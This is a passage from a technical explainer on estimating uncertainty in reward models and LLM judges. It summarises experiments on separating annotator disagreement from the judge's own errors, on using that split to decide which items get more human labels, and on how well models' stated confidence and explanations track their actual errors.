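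P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A leads by 3 points and both standard deviations are 1, A wins with probability 0.98. If both are 3, the same lead gives only 0.76. Training adjusts the means and variances together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The variance is meant to describe how much annotators disagree, so *RewardUQ* classes it as aleatoric. More data should make the estimate more accurate but not smaller, because annotators would still differ. The variance is also a learned output, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar responses. For the two Yoruba answers in test judgment 3, an English-trained model might output a small variance because most of its training pairs had one.

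As in the earlier example of annotators' ratings, the learned variance can absorb the model's own errors. In the unanimous world, the model can fit the seemingly random labels equally well with equal means or with large variances, and it can't correct this from single labels.

In a synthetic test with known hidden context, *Distributional Preference Learning* reports high variance for exactly the options whose ranking depended on that context. Detecting disagreement in real preferences is harder. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on data that included ties and distinguished slight from strong preferences, information that the original training loss ignores. The model's AUROC for identifying pairs with diverging preferences was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, meaning it would rank a contested pair above an uncontested one only about six times in ten.

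A variance for each response also doesn't show which annotators disagree with each other. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that these models average over the hidden context and so miss preferences that persist across comparisons. Suppose half the annotators always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones. An annotator's earlier choices would then predict the next one, but the reward model would treat the disagreement as noise.

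### A judge that predicts dice

A judge available only through a company's interface has no ensemble members to compare. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), Ryan Lail of Composo AI combines the judge's prediction of how annotators' labels will be distributed with any human labels that exist. The method counts the prediction as λ labels, where λ reflects how much the judge is trusted on that item, and adds the real labels to it.

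For example, suppose the judge predicts that 60% of annotators will choose A, and the trust is 5. The prediction then counts as three labels for A and two for B. Adding six human labels for A and four for B brings the totals to nine and six. The average is still 60%, so total uncertainty stays at 0.97 bits, but the epistemic part falls from 0.13 bits to 0.05 bits.

A regression uses features of the item to learn how far to trust the judge's prediction. These features include how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded and how close the item is to others that people have labelled. Training the regression requires items with repeated labels. If the judge predicts that 60% of annotators will prefer A, a single label has a 60% chance of being A, whatever the trust. Two labels will usually agree if trust is low, because the true share could be close to 0 or 1, but they will agree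 only about 52% of the time if trust is high, because the true share is then close to 60%.

Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from giving no information about the bias to strongly indicating it. Up to ten actual rolls per die served as labels, and the randomness of the die represented disagreement among annotators. The error was the distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

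| Estimate | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate followed its own target and was nearly unrelated to the other target. True disagreement and true error had a correlation of −0.23, so this separation did not come from the two quantities rising together.

However, the experiment made the hardest step easy by giving the regression the type of description as a feature, which identified the dice the judge had little information about. Real preference pairs have no such label. Total uncertainty was also a good guide to error here (correlation 0.57), because the judge predicted equal probabilities when it had no information. The difference was too small to show whether the epistemic estimate would be better for choosing which dice to escalate.

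### One hundred annotators per item

Lail's second experiment used real disagreement from ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. The same OpenAI model predicted the distribution of their answers. Its average error was 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.158 between two random halves of the human labels.

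Each item started with zero to ten human labels. Seven rules each chose 311 items, a tenth of the total, to receive more. Half of each item's labels were available for fitting and for adding later, and the other half were used to measure the error. The table shows how much error the new labels removed, summed over the chosen items, with random choice for comparison.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
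|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest expected benefit from one more label | 12.7 |
| Largest spread in the estimate | 12.1 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest total uncertainty after adding existing labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than random choice. This comparison was exploratory. Lail's planned main comparison used the expected benefit of one more label, and its advantage over total uncertainty was 4.5 units (interval −2.2 to 9.4).

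Choosing the items with the fewest labels did almost as well as the epistemic ranking, because the two rules used nearly the same information. The regression gave the judge similar trust on almost every item, worth about five labels. The number of human labels varied much more, so an item's total evidence ranged from about 5 to 15. Under squared error, the benefit of another label falls with the square of the total evidence plus one:

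benefit = (disagreement in the current estimate) / (λ + n + 1)²

Here n is the number of existing labels. With λ = 5, the denominator is 36 for an item with no labels and 256 for an item with ten, so the unlabelled item gains about seven times as much if the estimated disagreement is the same. The epistemic ranking therefore mostly followed the label counts. Its lead of 0.7 units has an interval from −6.3 to 7.1, so the experiment cannot show which rule is better.

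The result helps developers decide where to add labels to a partly labelled dataset. It is much less informative about a gate for new judgments, because new response pairs have no labels yet. When every label count is zero and trust is also equal, the epistemic ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by total uncertainty. In Lail's simulations, the advantage of the epistemic ranking disappeared when all items had the same evidence. The gate would have to rely on differences in trust, which ChaosNLI barely tested because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the sentence pairs.

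### Asking the judge for an interval

A simpler approach is to ask the judge how uncertain it is. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg also had GPT-5 add a 95% interval around its score for each response. With a budget to check a quarter of the prompts against the reference labels, the results were:

| Prompts checked | Average quality of the chosen response (0 to 1) | Share of attainable gain over random checking |
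|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin between the top two scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest intervals | 0.808 | 26% |
| Best possible selection | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin was almost useless here because the top two scores nearly always tied, but interval width could still distinguish between tied prompts. It captured a similar share of the gain, 25%, on 150 prompts that Landesberg had held out. However, the improvement over random checking was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

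Wide intervals were only slightly more common when GPT-5 chose the wrong response (a correlation of 0.08). They were a better sign of how much quality a wrong choice would lose (0.34), which makes them useful for deciding what to check. But the experiment could not show whether wide intervals marked prompts that GPT-5 understood poorly or prompts on which people would disagree, because the reference data had only one quality score per response.

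Repeating the scoring five times worked about as well, since the standard deviation of the repeated scores had the same 0.26 correlation with the gain from checking as interval width did. Averaging the repeated scores also reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%. An adaptive version, which repeated the scoring only for the top two responses when they were close, kept 87% of that improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

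On the full set of 5,000 prompts, a rule that combined the margin with the average score of the four responses, an easily computed sign of difficulty, captured 18% of the attainable gain at the same budget. The two samples are not directly comparable, but interval width may be useful partly because it identifies prompts where all the responses scored poorly.

### What stated confidence adds

Interval width was useful in Landesberg's experiment even though the intervals themselves were too narrow and contained the reference score only 74% of the time. In Lail's dice experiment, by contrast, a direct question about confidence produced answers that were worse than useless as a warning:

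| Description of the die | Judge's average error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information and stated low confidence when its predictions were almost perfect. Lail gives two different figures for the error on directional descriptions, but this pattern holds with either. Across individual dice, confidence was slightly higher where the error was larger (correlation 0.22), possibly because the question about confidence was unclear. A judge could be sure that equal probabilities are the best guess for an undescribed die, or unsure how a strongly biased die will land on the next roll. Asking for an interval around a score leaves less room for such misreadings, but no experiment has compared the two questions on the same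 judgments.

The wording also matters when the judge compares two responses. On 490 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge for the probability that A was better and also read the probabilities it assigned to the words "A" and "B" when choosing. Stated probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and A was better in 76% of those pairs. Word probabilities for A above 0.8 averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of those pairs. But the stated probabilities were not reliable throughout their range, since A was better less often when they were between 0.6 and 0.8 (46%) than when they were between 0.4 and 0.6 (53%).

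Even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.5 would not show whether annotators were split or unanimous. A developer could also ask the judge why it is uncertain. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models this way on over 3,500 questions. The models could answer, report that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or report that it was beyond their abilities. The scores below, out of 100, combine how often a model recognised each problem with how often its report was correct.

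| Model and type of question | Recognising a flawed question | Recognising its own limits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, knowledge | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, knowledge | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, reasoning | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Some models did well on both tasks, but more accurate models did not reliably give better explanations. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B answered slightly more questions correctly than the ordinary version, but never correctly identified its own limits on the reasoning questions. Newer models may do better. Ren, Wang and colleagues improved two small models' explanations through reinforcement learning on rewritten mathematics problems.

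A flawed question also differs from a matter of taste, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how well a judge would recognise a contested pair. Ren, Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason tend to attribute their failures to the question. That mistake would still be harmful in a gate. If a judge said that people disagree about the Yoruba pair in test judgment 3, a gate that relied on this explanation would record a tie instead of escalating.
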